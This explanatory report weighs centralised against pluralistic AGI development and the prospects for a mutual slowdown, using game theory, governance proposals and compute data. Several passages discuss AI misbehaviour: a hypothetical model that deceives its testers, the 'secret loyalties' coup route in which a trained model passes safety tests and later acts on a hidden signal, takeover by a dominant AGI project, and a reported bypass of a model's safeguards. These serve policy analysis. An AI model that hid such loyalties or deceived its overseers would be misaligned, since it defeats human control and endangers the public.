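# One Project or Many: How Advanced AI Should Be Developed, and Whether Rival States Can Pause

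## What the two questions are, and who builds advanced AI now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all of it. A small number of organisations, called frontier developers, train the most capable AI models of their time, and several of them openly aim to build AGI or something beyond it. People who worry about where this leads disagree on two questions. The first is whether advanced AI is safer with many independent developers or under one coordinated authority. The second is whether states that distrust each other can credibly agree to slow or stop its development.

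Deciding how many projects should build advanced AI doesn't settle how fast they should go or whether they should pause. A government could merge all its AI companies into one project and run it as fast as the electricity supply allows. A treaty could limit how fast fifty competing companies develop AI without merging them. But the answer to one question can affect the other. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that argues tentatively against a merger, considers what would happen if the United States pooled its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models). Pooling might extend the American lead over China, which would leave more time to pause later, but pausing might also be politically harder for a project founded to beat China.

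### What centralisation can mean

Development is centralised when one project builds advanced AI, or when several do so under one authority that can direct or stop them. It is pluralistic when several independent actors build it and none can direct or stop the others. Real arrangements can be centralised in one respect and pluralistic in another.

The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* depend partly on whether a single dominant actor leads development or several compete. Several frontier projects now compete, closely enough that first place keeps changing. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard.

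Separately, a project can belong to a state or to shareholders, and its hardware can have a different owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Google DeepMind's parent company owns an enormous amount of hardware.

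Developers also differ in who may use their models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved customers. In the same week, PYMNTS reported, Baidu released a model with open weights, which are published trained parameters that anyone with enough hardware can run and modify. A single project could also grant wide access. Forethought imagines one whose models many companies may adapt and sell. But a monopolist could withdraw access more easily, because it would share as a matter of policy, while competing firms share because they need the customers.

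Oversight varies too. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the speed of Anthropic's research that autumn at the company's invitation, and Anthropic redacted much of the result. The authority may also be national or international. The Manhattan Project answered mainly to the US government, while CERN, the European physics laboratory, answers to a council of its member states. An AI laboratory on either model would be equally centralised, but Beijing would be unlikely to view the two the same way.

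Suppose twenty separately owned companies each need a licence for every large training run, and one regulator can refuse it. Development is then centralised despite the number of companies, because one authority can stop the work. American nuclear power already runs roughly this way: utilities own the reactors, and a federal commission can order any of them to shut down. If the regulator could only collect reports and issue fines, development would remain pluralistic. Having many companies under one licensing authority deserves more attention than it usually gets, since it might ease some of the competitive pressure, as a single project would, without a merger. Forethought's best guess is that regulating away the bad effects of racing between Western companies is "pretty feasible", but nobody has yet tried it on frontier AI.

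### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown is development at a deliberately reduced pace, which its advocates in 2026 often call pacing. A pause is a temporary halt to raising AI capability, with a stated condition or date for resuming. A ban prohibits a kind of AI development and sets no date for resuming.

A slowdown would probably limit the inputs to AI development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats a cap on compute, or a limit on using AI to automate AI research, as typical. It distinguishes these from release delays, in which a company keeps training stronger models but holds each one back longer for testing. With a release delay, the public gets new models later, but the company's own capability grows just as fast. If the main danger is what a developer can do with a model internally, a release delay does little to reduce it.

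Restraint also differs by who else has to join in. Unilateral restraint means one developer or country holds back whatever the others do. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could do this to some extent and keep its lead, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. Mutual restraint means rivals commit to hold back together. Conditional restraint means a developer promises to slow down if its rivals do, or for as long as it stays far enough ahead.

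Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the second kind of condition in a September 2026 essay, writing that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead their companies hold over Chinese companies. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that none of them had a clear answer. Without a specific number, a government can always declare the condition unmet.

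### Three games that rivals may be playing

Much of the argument about mutual restraint uses ideas from game theory. In a simple example, two rivals, A and B, can each stop or continue. The table shows how each rival ranks the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A stops, B continues | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
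| A continues, B stops | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by continuing, whatever B does. A gets 4 rather than 3 if B stops, and 2 rather than 1 if B continues. B reasons the same way, so both continue, although both would have preferred to stop together. In the assurance game, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue if the other continues, so stopping together and continuing together are both stable.

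A's best choice depends on how much it trusts B in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the ranks are amounts and *p* is the probability A assigns to B stopping. In the assurance game, stopping is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so A should stop once *p* exceeds one half. If being left behind would be a disaster, say −7 in place of 1, the threshold rises to 0.9. In the prisoner's dilemma, stopping is worth 1 + 2*p* and continuing 2 + 2*p*, so continuing is better by the same margin at every value of *p*. Better information about B can therefore lead A to stop in an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, information alone doesn't change A's best choice, and the parties have to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever continues.

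Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to both companies and countries, because whoever slows alone risks defeat. But a developer that stops alone also does worst in an assurance game. The difference is that a developer that knew the others had stopped would stop too in an assurance game, but carry on in a prisoner's dilemma. In a petition for an international framework to slow development, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies concede that no company can step back by itself. People in an assurance game would say this, but so would people in a prisoner's dilemma who hoped to carry on after everyone else had stopped.

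How much reason someone has to want to win the race to advanced AI alone depends largely on what they believe about the technology. They have a strong reason if they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, but little reason if they think the winner would lose control of what it built.

The security dilemma describes how distrust grows. When a state takes a step to make itself safer, its rival cannot tell that step from preparation for an attack and responds in kind. Both end up less safe, although neither meant harm. Amodei's position runs this risk. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down, and some of the people Qian met wanted tighter export controls for the same reason. To Beijing, such measures may look much like an attempt to win. Forethought expects China to react similarly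 to a merged American project, by speeding up and trying harder to steal model weights. Each round of this lowers *p* on both sides.

### Who builds advanced AI now

American companies build the most capable AI models. Epoch AI reports that since 2023 every model at the top of its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, has come from the United States. The number of American companies at the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions.

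Epoch AI estimates the computing power used by five AI developers in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error ranges are wide, and Epoch AI acknowledges that Google DeepMind may have used the most.

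China has more developers but much less money. Gul describes a changing group of dozens. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, they include giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), and most publish the weights of their best models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that the six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

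The United States leads China by more in hardware than in models. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is a ratio of roughly seven to one by location. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the ratio between the two countries' leading developers is about sixteen to one, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes all these figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute, with a range from 290,000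 to 1.6 million.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier developers. A rule that bound only those developers would therefore leave out a large number of chips.

The usual estimate, from Epoch AI, is that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier in capability by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It also estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China could not follow American work. Much of the difference comes from distillation, in which a developer trains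 its model on a stronger model's answers.

Other estimates of the gap are both larger and smaller. CAISI, a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and found the gap widening, though The Decoder pointed out that independent measurements show it roughly constant. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag may reach nine months as export controls hamper Chinese developers and American companies crack down on distillation. By contrast, Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March.

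Part of that last conflict comes from comparing percentages with months. On Epoch AI's index, four months of progress in early 2026 came to about 8 points on a score near 158, or 5%, so a small percentage gap can equal several months of progress. But Stanford's report also says the two countries have traded the lead since early 2025, which does contradict Epoch AI. The estimates in months are more useful here because pauses and head starts are also measured in time.

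Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also reports an October estimate that puts them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model in that area. Because the October figure covers only cyber capabilities, it is weak evidence that the general lag has grown.

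Both questions are urgent in 2026 because AI now does a growing share of AI research. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. METR estimated in a November study that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still control the process. If they come to matter less, there could be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. Even at the present rate, a developer seven months behind Anthropic would be missing what used to be 13 months of progress. Developers, including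 Amodei, now ask for a slower pace.

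## The case for one coordinated project

The theoretical case for centralised development is older than OpenAI or Anthropic. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Any of these could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to, such as ending an arms race.

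Bostrom thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but he didn't assume it would be a good one. Unlike a badly run state, a bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it or set it a better example, and its people couldn't leave. It might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

A single AGI project wouldn't be a singleton at first, because other states would still have their armies and their own AI. It might become one if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of notes on AGI projects run jointly by several governments, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in all but name after a large enough intelligence explosion. For that reason, Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democracies run that project, under explicitly temporary rules.

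### Why some technologies might need global governance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to want something like a singleton despite the dangers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been beneficial so far and some have been mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

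He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many actors act in their own interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

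Advanced AI could fit this description in two ways. Dangerous AI might become so cheap that someone who wants mass destruction gets hold of it. Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, thought this especially likely if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, if progress depends on software more than on compute, and if developers are bad at keeping secrets. Alternatively, only a few actors might have AI, but it might give them strong incentives to take terrible risks. Bostrom gives the example of a race to superintelligence in which the leader has to launch its AI before it is safe or lose its lead to someone less careful. Better policing doesn't help much when states are taking the risks, so he concludes that only effective global governance would reliably solve the problem.

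This argument works only if AI is a black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains one, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. Part of his evidence is that experts miss things. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing, and the bomb yielded 15. That is a good reason for humility about powerful technologies in general, but we can learn little from it about AI in particular. Bergal's conditions are easier to check, and the evidence on them is mixed. The short lag of open-weight models is consistent with her worry about secrecy, but training a frontier model still takes an enormous amount of compute.

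The argument also holds only if the present world order can't cope. Nuclear weapons are the obvious test, and the world has passed it so far. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. Bostrom thinks luck may have played a large part. He cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, but acknowledges that scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. We can't tell which view is right from a single run of history. Bostrom also points out that a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, which gave governments something to control. Governments may be able to control advanced chips in the same way, but only while frontier AI training requires large numbers of them.

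Even if Bostrom is right on both counts, his argument supports an authority that can forbid dangerous development everywhere, but doesn't show that this authority should build AGI itself. A global regulator that licensed every large training run would be enough. An American project would leave the United States and China in the semi-anarchic condition relative to each other, even if it had no domestic competitors. Bostrom allows that one superpower could in theory become dominant enough to impose order on the rest, but it would probably have to win the kind of race he worries about. The case for a single project therefore has to rest mainly on more practical claims.

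### What one project could do that several can't

Suppose an American company finds signs that its next model deceives its testers, and wants three months to investigate. Its American competitors are close enough that it could lose first place in that time. When other developers are close behind, a company that spends time on safeguards may lose the race to someone less scrupulous, as Bostrom (2025) explains in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a paper that compares ways to own and run an AGI project.

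If the American companies merged, their nearest competitor would be Chinese and, by Epoch AI's usual estimate, about seven months behind. The project could take its three months and still be ahead. It wouldn't need to persuade other companies to wait, or to trust them when they promise to.

A merged project would also have more compute and more safety researchers than any one company. Together, the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 used 3.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. A merged project could use some of this compute for safety research. Safety researchers who now work for competing companies could examine the same model and share everything they found.

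William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that a month's delay could be worth much more once AI can do research than it is now, because far more labour will then be available for safety work. He would accept AGI arriving earlier if its developers gained more control over when to stop and start. Earlier arrival is a real drawback of his plan, because he wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

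A single project could do all these things, but it might not. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no domestic competitor either. Before the first test, its scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom thinks that if they had found a 1% chance, and had needed ten more years of study to settle the matter, the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The leaders of an American AGI project could easily reason the same way about China, since a merger removes only the pressure to beat other American companies.

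### Who would own, run and stop it

In the Manhattan Project model, one government owns the project and runs it in secret. The original project did have foreign partners. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to work together, and Canada had a smaller part. But in 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Bostrom points out that a purely American AGI project would leave 95.8% of the world's population without ownership or influence.

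Bostrom thinks a "CERN for AGI" would be fairer than a national project and perhaps more acceptable to other great powers. CERN gives each member state one vote. But an international AGI laboratory would be hard to secure, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protections. CERN doesn't have this problem because it has little reason to keep its physics secret. Founding such a laboratory also wouldn't stop companies and states from running their own projects.

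Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis addressed that gap in 2023 by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI. The proposal does not settle the hardest question, which is whether such a moratorium is politically feasible.

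MacAskill's design follows Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The table compares all four.

| Design | Who owns it | Who votes | Who gets access | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan model | One government | Nobody outside that government | Whoever the government chooses | That government |
| CERN model | Member states | Member states, one vote each | Members; wider release undecided | The members' council |
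| MAGIC | Member states | Member states | Members share the benefits | The consortium, whose members also ban rival projects |
| Intelsat for AGI | Countries and companies, with 52% for the US | Countries, in proportion to equity | Members, and other countries that keep the rules | A majority of votes, or founding members with kill switches |

### Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat is an attractive precedent because the United States shared control of a strategic technology that it could have built alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some Europeans had to agree. For matters such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of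 deadlock, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. A new agreement capped the American share at 40% from 1973.

MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because the chip supply chain depends on them. Taiwan matters at least as much, but he leaves it out as a founder to make China more likely to join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes.

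Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the same note, includes the full draft treaty. The treaty lets members train a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations only if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model won't be able to meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respect the same limit and don't attack members receive a share of profits, access to models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that break the rules lose all AI-related trade.

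Most decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model and what values to give it, would take two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary of the plan says two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but his draft treaty omits this condition. Until someone buys the final 23% of the equity, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 points in use, or 67.5%. If only those shares count, it could pass every major decision alone under the draft, including amendments to the treaty. Much the same would happen if companies bought nearly all of the 23%, because their shares carry no votes. If the founders' condition were restored, the United States would need five other founders to agree.

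MacAskill's other protections against an American takeover are also missing from the draft treaty. One is to give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. He concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. He would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. This would protect a stored copy, but the operator has to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the data centres would be in the United States.

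MacAskill expects many of the plan's specifics to be wrong, calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world, and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Since writing the note, he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI do what its developers intend. Forethought doesn't plan to pursue most of this research further. Another note in its series proposes much less than a joint project. Once AI crosses certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties.

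The satellite precedent also has a weakness that better voting rules wouldn't fix. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, but armed forces built their own networks and the Soviet Union set up a rival in 1971. These did Intelsat little harm, whereas a military AGI project outside the consortium, or a serious rival like the Soviet one, would put the consortium's members back in a race.

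### One body for the largest training runs

A more limited design would centralise only pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. A single body would do all the largest pre-training runs and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could train models further where those tests required it, or to make AI agents for its own research, but it could do nothing else. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access to them.

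The attraction is that Western companies would stop racing to train ever larger models, while customers would still have a choice of suppliers. The central body couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or use the profits from a worldwide business to lobby politicians. But it would have the most capable models before anyone else, along with agents that can do AI research, so someone would have to make sure it didn't use them for its own ends.

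It is also getting harder to say where the dangerous part of training ends. Developers now get much of a model's ability after pre-training, through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. If the companies could do as much of this as they liked, they could keep racing there. The boundary would work better if it were based on what a model can do. Forethought suggests something like this for international projects, which would restrict the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought admits that developers may not be able to separate the two.

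### Would a national project make rivals speed up?

A merged American project could worsen the security dilemma with China. Bostrom argues that rivals would have more reason to build their own AGI if America ran a Manhattan project than if AGI were being built by companies whose shares they could buy. As shareholders, they would receive some of the profits and have some say. He prefers this kind of open investment, in one company or several, although much of the theory behind centralisation comes from his earlier work. He admits that shares alone aren't currently enough to make America's rivals give up building their own AGI.

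Supporters of a merger can reply that China is already trying to catch up and that a chip shortage limits how much faster it can go. This is a fair point about training, but a weaker one about theft. Spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union test a bomb four years after the war. Bostrom, drawing on the historian David Holloway, estimates that they saved it no more than a year or two. A similar saving today would erase a seven-month lead.

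An international project might provoke China less, but it would have to offer China something worth having. Under MacAskill's plan, China could join and buy equity but could not be a founder, because he presumes the United States would not accept that. If China stayed outside and kept the rules, its guaranteed stake would come from the 10% he reserves for countries in good standing. Half of that is split equally among countries and half by population, so China would get a little under 1% of the project, against 52% for the United States. A great power seems unlikely to give up its own frontier AI for that unless it believed the race was likely to end in disaster. The objection is therefore strong against a national project and still has some force against a coalition the United States controls.

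### Could a monopoly do the job well?

MacAskill takes the risk of mismanagement seriously, since a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or make a mistake that lets AI escape human control. Governments and international organisations also have little experience running frontier AI projects. When Bostrom wrote in 2025, none was publicly known to be running one.

The usual answer is to let the governments set the rules and pay companies to do the work. Intelsat did this with some success. A private American company managed it and awarded contracts competitively, and Forethought notes that Intelsat launched its first satellite within a year and reached every continent within five. But everyone could tell whether a satellite worked, whereas a project that trained an AI with hidden flaws might not find out until much later and would have no other developer's model for comparison.

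Intelsat's shortcomings also eventually became clear through competition, as regional satellite systems and then fibre-optic cables took much of its business. An AGI monopoly that worked as intended would prevent such alternatives. MacAskill's plan permits hiring two or three companies to build models separately, under one authority that could stop them all, which would restore some basis for comparison. The contractors might compete for the next contract, but the authority could set the timetable and reward them for finding flaws in each other's models.

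## The case for many independent developers

An authority that hires competing contractors gets some benefits of competition, but it still controls everything they build. Supporters of pluralistic development see that control as the main danger. They also expect independent developers to catch more of each other's mistakes.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. By default, the project's board will decide what rules and values the AGI follows. If the AGI does what the board wants, the board controls every AI system the project builds. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon turn those systems into superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed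 and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could give up some of this power, for instance by publishing its models' weights, but nobody could force it to.

Much depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project relies on outside suppliers. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of these. It thinks a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can take it over. A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war, or stop supplying what chipmakers need, until the project shared its model weights. But several of the countries that could cut off these supplies would be founders of MacAskill's international project.

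Forethought still favours a coalition of democracies, because the other members could oppose one that became authoritarian. Pluralists instead conclude from the same reasoning that no project should get so far ahead that its internal rules are the only check on it. Other countries also might not wait to see whether those rules work. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay calling for more attention to decentralised scenarios, warns that rivals with weapons of mass destruction might strike first if they believed a takeover was coming.

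Opponents of a single project sometimes compare it to the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. People behave decently partly because they depend on others with similar power, who can refuse to deal with them. Someone who could take over the world would no longer need anyone's cooperation, and the people who most wanted that position would fight hardest to get it. A single project also raises a problem of legitimacy, because everyone else would live at its mercy, which is objectionable in the way that slavery is objectionable even under a kind master. A coalition would be more legitimate if its citizens had agreed to it, but they might have little time to decide during an intelligence explosion. Two or three projects would also be better than one, provided they didn't collude.

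### AI-enabled coups

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders or let a revolt succeed. Anyone planning a coup needs cooperation too. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could let them do without it, even in established democracies.

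A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. This might not look like a plot, since armies normally want equipment that follows orders. Once machines made up enough of the force, he could tell them to arrest his opponents and ignore the courts without needing any officer to agree. Designers could make this harder by building military AI that refuses illegal orders.

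AI could also have secret loyalties. An executive with enough control over training might train a model to serve him and still pass its safety tests. If the army then bought the model, perhaps to run autonomous weapons, he could later signal it to act for him. If the model also helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. He wouldn't need to control the whole army, because small forces have carried out successful coups when the rest of the army didn't intervene.

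Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. A project's leaders, or the officials who oversee it, could use a new model to plan strategy, hack opponents, design weapons and persuade the public before anyone else had anything comparable. Ordinarily they would need a large expert staff for this, some of whom might object or talk to a journalist. Copies of a model that did whatever they asked could replace that staff and remove this check on their power.

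Having several independent developers would make secret loyalties and exclusive access less dangerous. If an army bought its AI from three companies, a plotter at one of them would have to defeat the other two companies' machines. Rival developers could also examine a suspicious model with tools that its maker hadn't tampered with. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. But this does little to stop a general whose machines obey him openly, because he could write that requirement into every supplier's contract. More developers also means more executives who could plant a secret loyalty, although each would have less to gain from it.

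### Catching mistakes

Suppose a model has a hidden flaw that any one developer's tests would miss 30% of the time. If three developers test the model independently, all three will miss the flaw only 2.7% of the time. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* notes that once members of the public can use a model, they often find problems that extensive testing before release missed. A single project would probably put fewer resources into testing than a whole industry.

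That calculation assumes the developers' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely. Developers use similar methods and train on much of the same text. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat developed a volatile, sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B. They think this is because later models were trained on the many conversations with Sydney that people posted online. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could copy flaws even more directly. If developers imitate each other, ten of them may give little more protection than two independent ones.

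Variety also limits the damage from flaws that nobody finds in time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread across the world. They expect similar trouble if many products depend on one AI model. They add that when only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers have the deep access that much safety research needs.

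Users also need other developers to turn to if one restricts or withdraws its models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how, after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic switched requests that looked like attempts at distillation to a weaker model without telling users. Researchers objected, and on 11 June 2026 Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. The next day Amazon told the White House about a way round Fable's safeguards. The White House placed export controls covering all foreign nationals on Fable and Mythos, another Anthropic model. Anthropic found the order too complicated to comply with and withdrew both models entirely.

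Anthropic's customers could switch to another company, which they couldn't have done if a single project had built all advanced AI. But the White House could have given every American developer the same order. To be safe from such an order, users would need developers in other countries, or open-weight models they had already downloaded.

### Defensive acceleration

Pluralists disagree about what else a world with many developers would need. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposes to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they don't hand more power to a central authority. He calls this programme d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He thinks defence and decentralisation support each other, because people who can easily defend themselves don't need a powerful ruler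 to protect them. If attack is easy, he expects fighting and eventually rule by the strongest.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042 to show how this could work. Air filters in buildings slow the virus down. Pocket testers warn people when the virus is in the room, and about 60% of them put on a mask in response, or stay at home if they test positive. Each infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to catch whoever released the virus, or watch everyone in case they release one.

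AI safety researchers replied that the world might not have time for this, with AGI perhaps three years away and superintelligence three years after that. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and offered two measures to buy time. One is legal liability for the harm AI causes, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, to give them a reason to secure it. The other is a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures every week from three major international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies couldn't make an exception for a particular army.

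Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI development under this scheme, so the scheme would be centralised in an important sense. Buterin considers both measures temporary, because he expects a laptop to match a supercomputer from five years earlier.

### Polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, her term for several authorities making decisions independently within shared rules. Her Nobel lecture describes her research on police forces in American cities in the 1970s, when reformers wanted to merge small forces into large ones. She and her colleagues found that small forces served similar neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that some services, such as crime laboratories, worked better at a large scale. She also found fishing and farming communities that had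 looked after shared fish stocks and irrigation systems for generations without a central government in charge.

For AI, this might mean several national regulators, courts and insurers that set their own requirements, and perhaps one large laboratory that tests models for all of them. If one regulator made a bad rule, the others could see the results and avoid it. But members of the communities Ostrom studied could usually watch each other, punish cheats mildly at first and recover from a mistake. AI developers can hide much of what they do, and a bad enough accident would leave nobody to learn from it. Her findings therefore support having many regulators much more strongly for ordinary harms than for catastrophic ones.

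### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and consider catastrophic loss of control by far its most speculative risk. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means making harm less likely when something goes wrong and less severe when it occurs. Most of their proposals would be useful however AI turns out, including protection for whistleblowers, mandatory accident reports and help for software companies that use AI to find their own security holes. They would also spread authority among several regulators, the only part of their programme that directly overlaps with Ostrom's.

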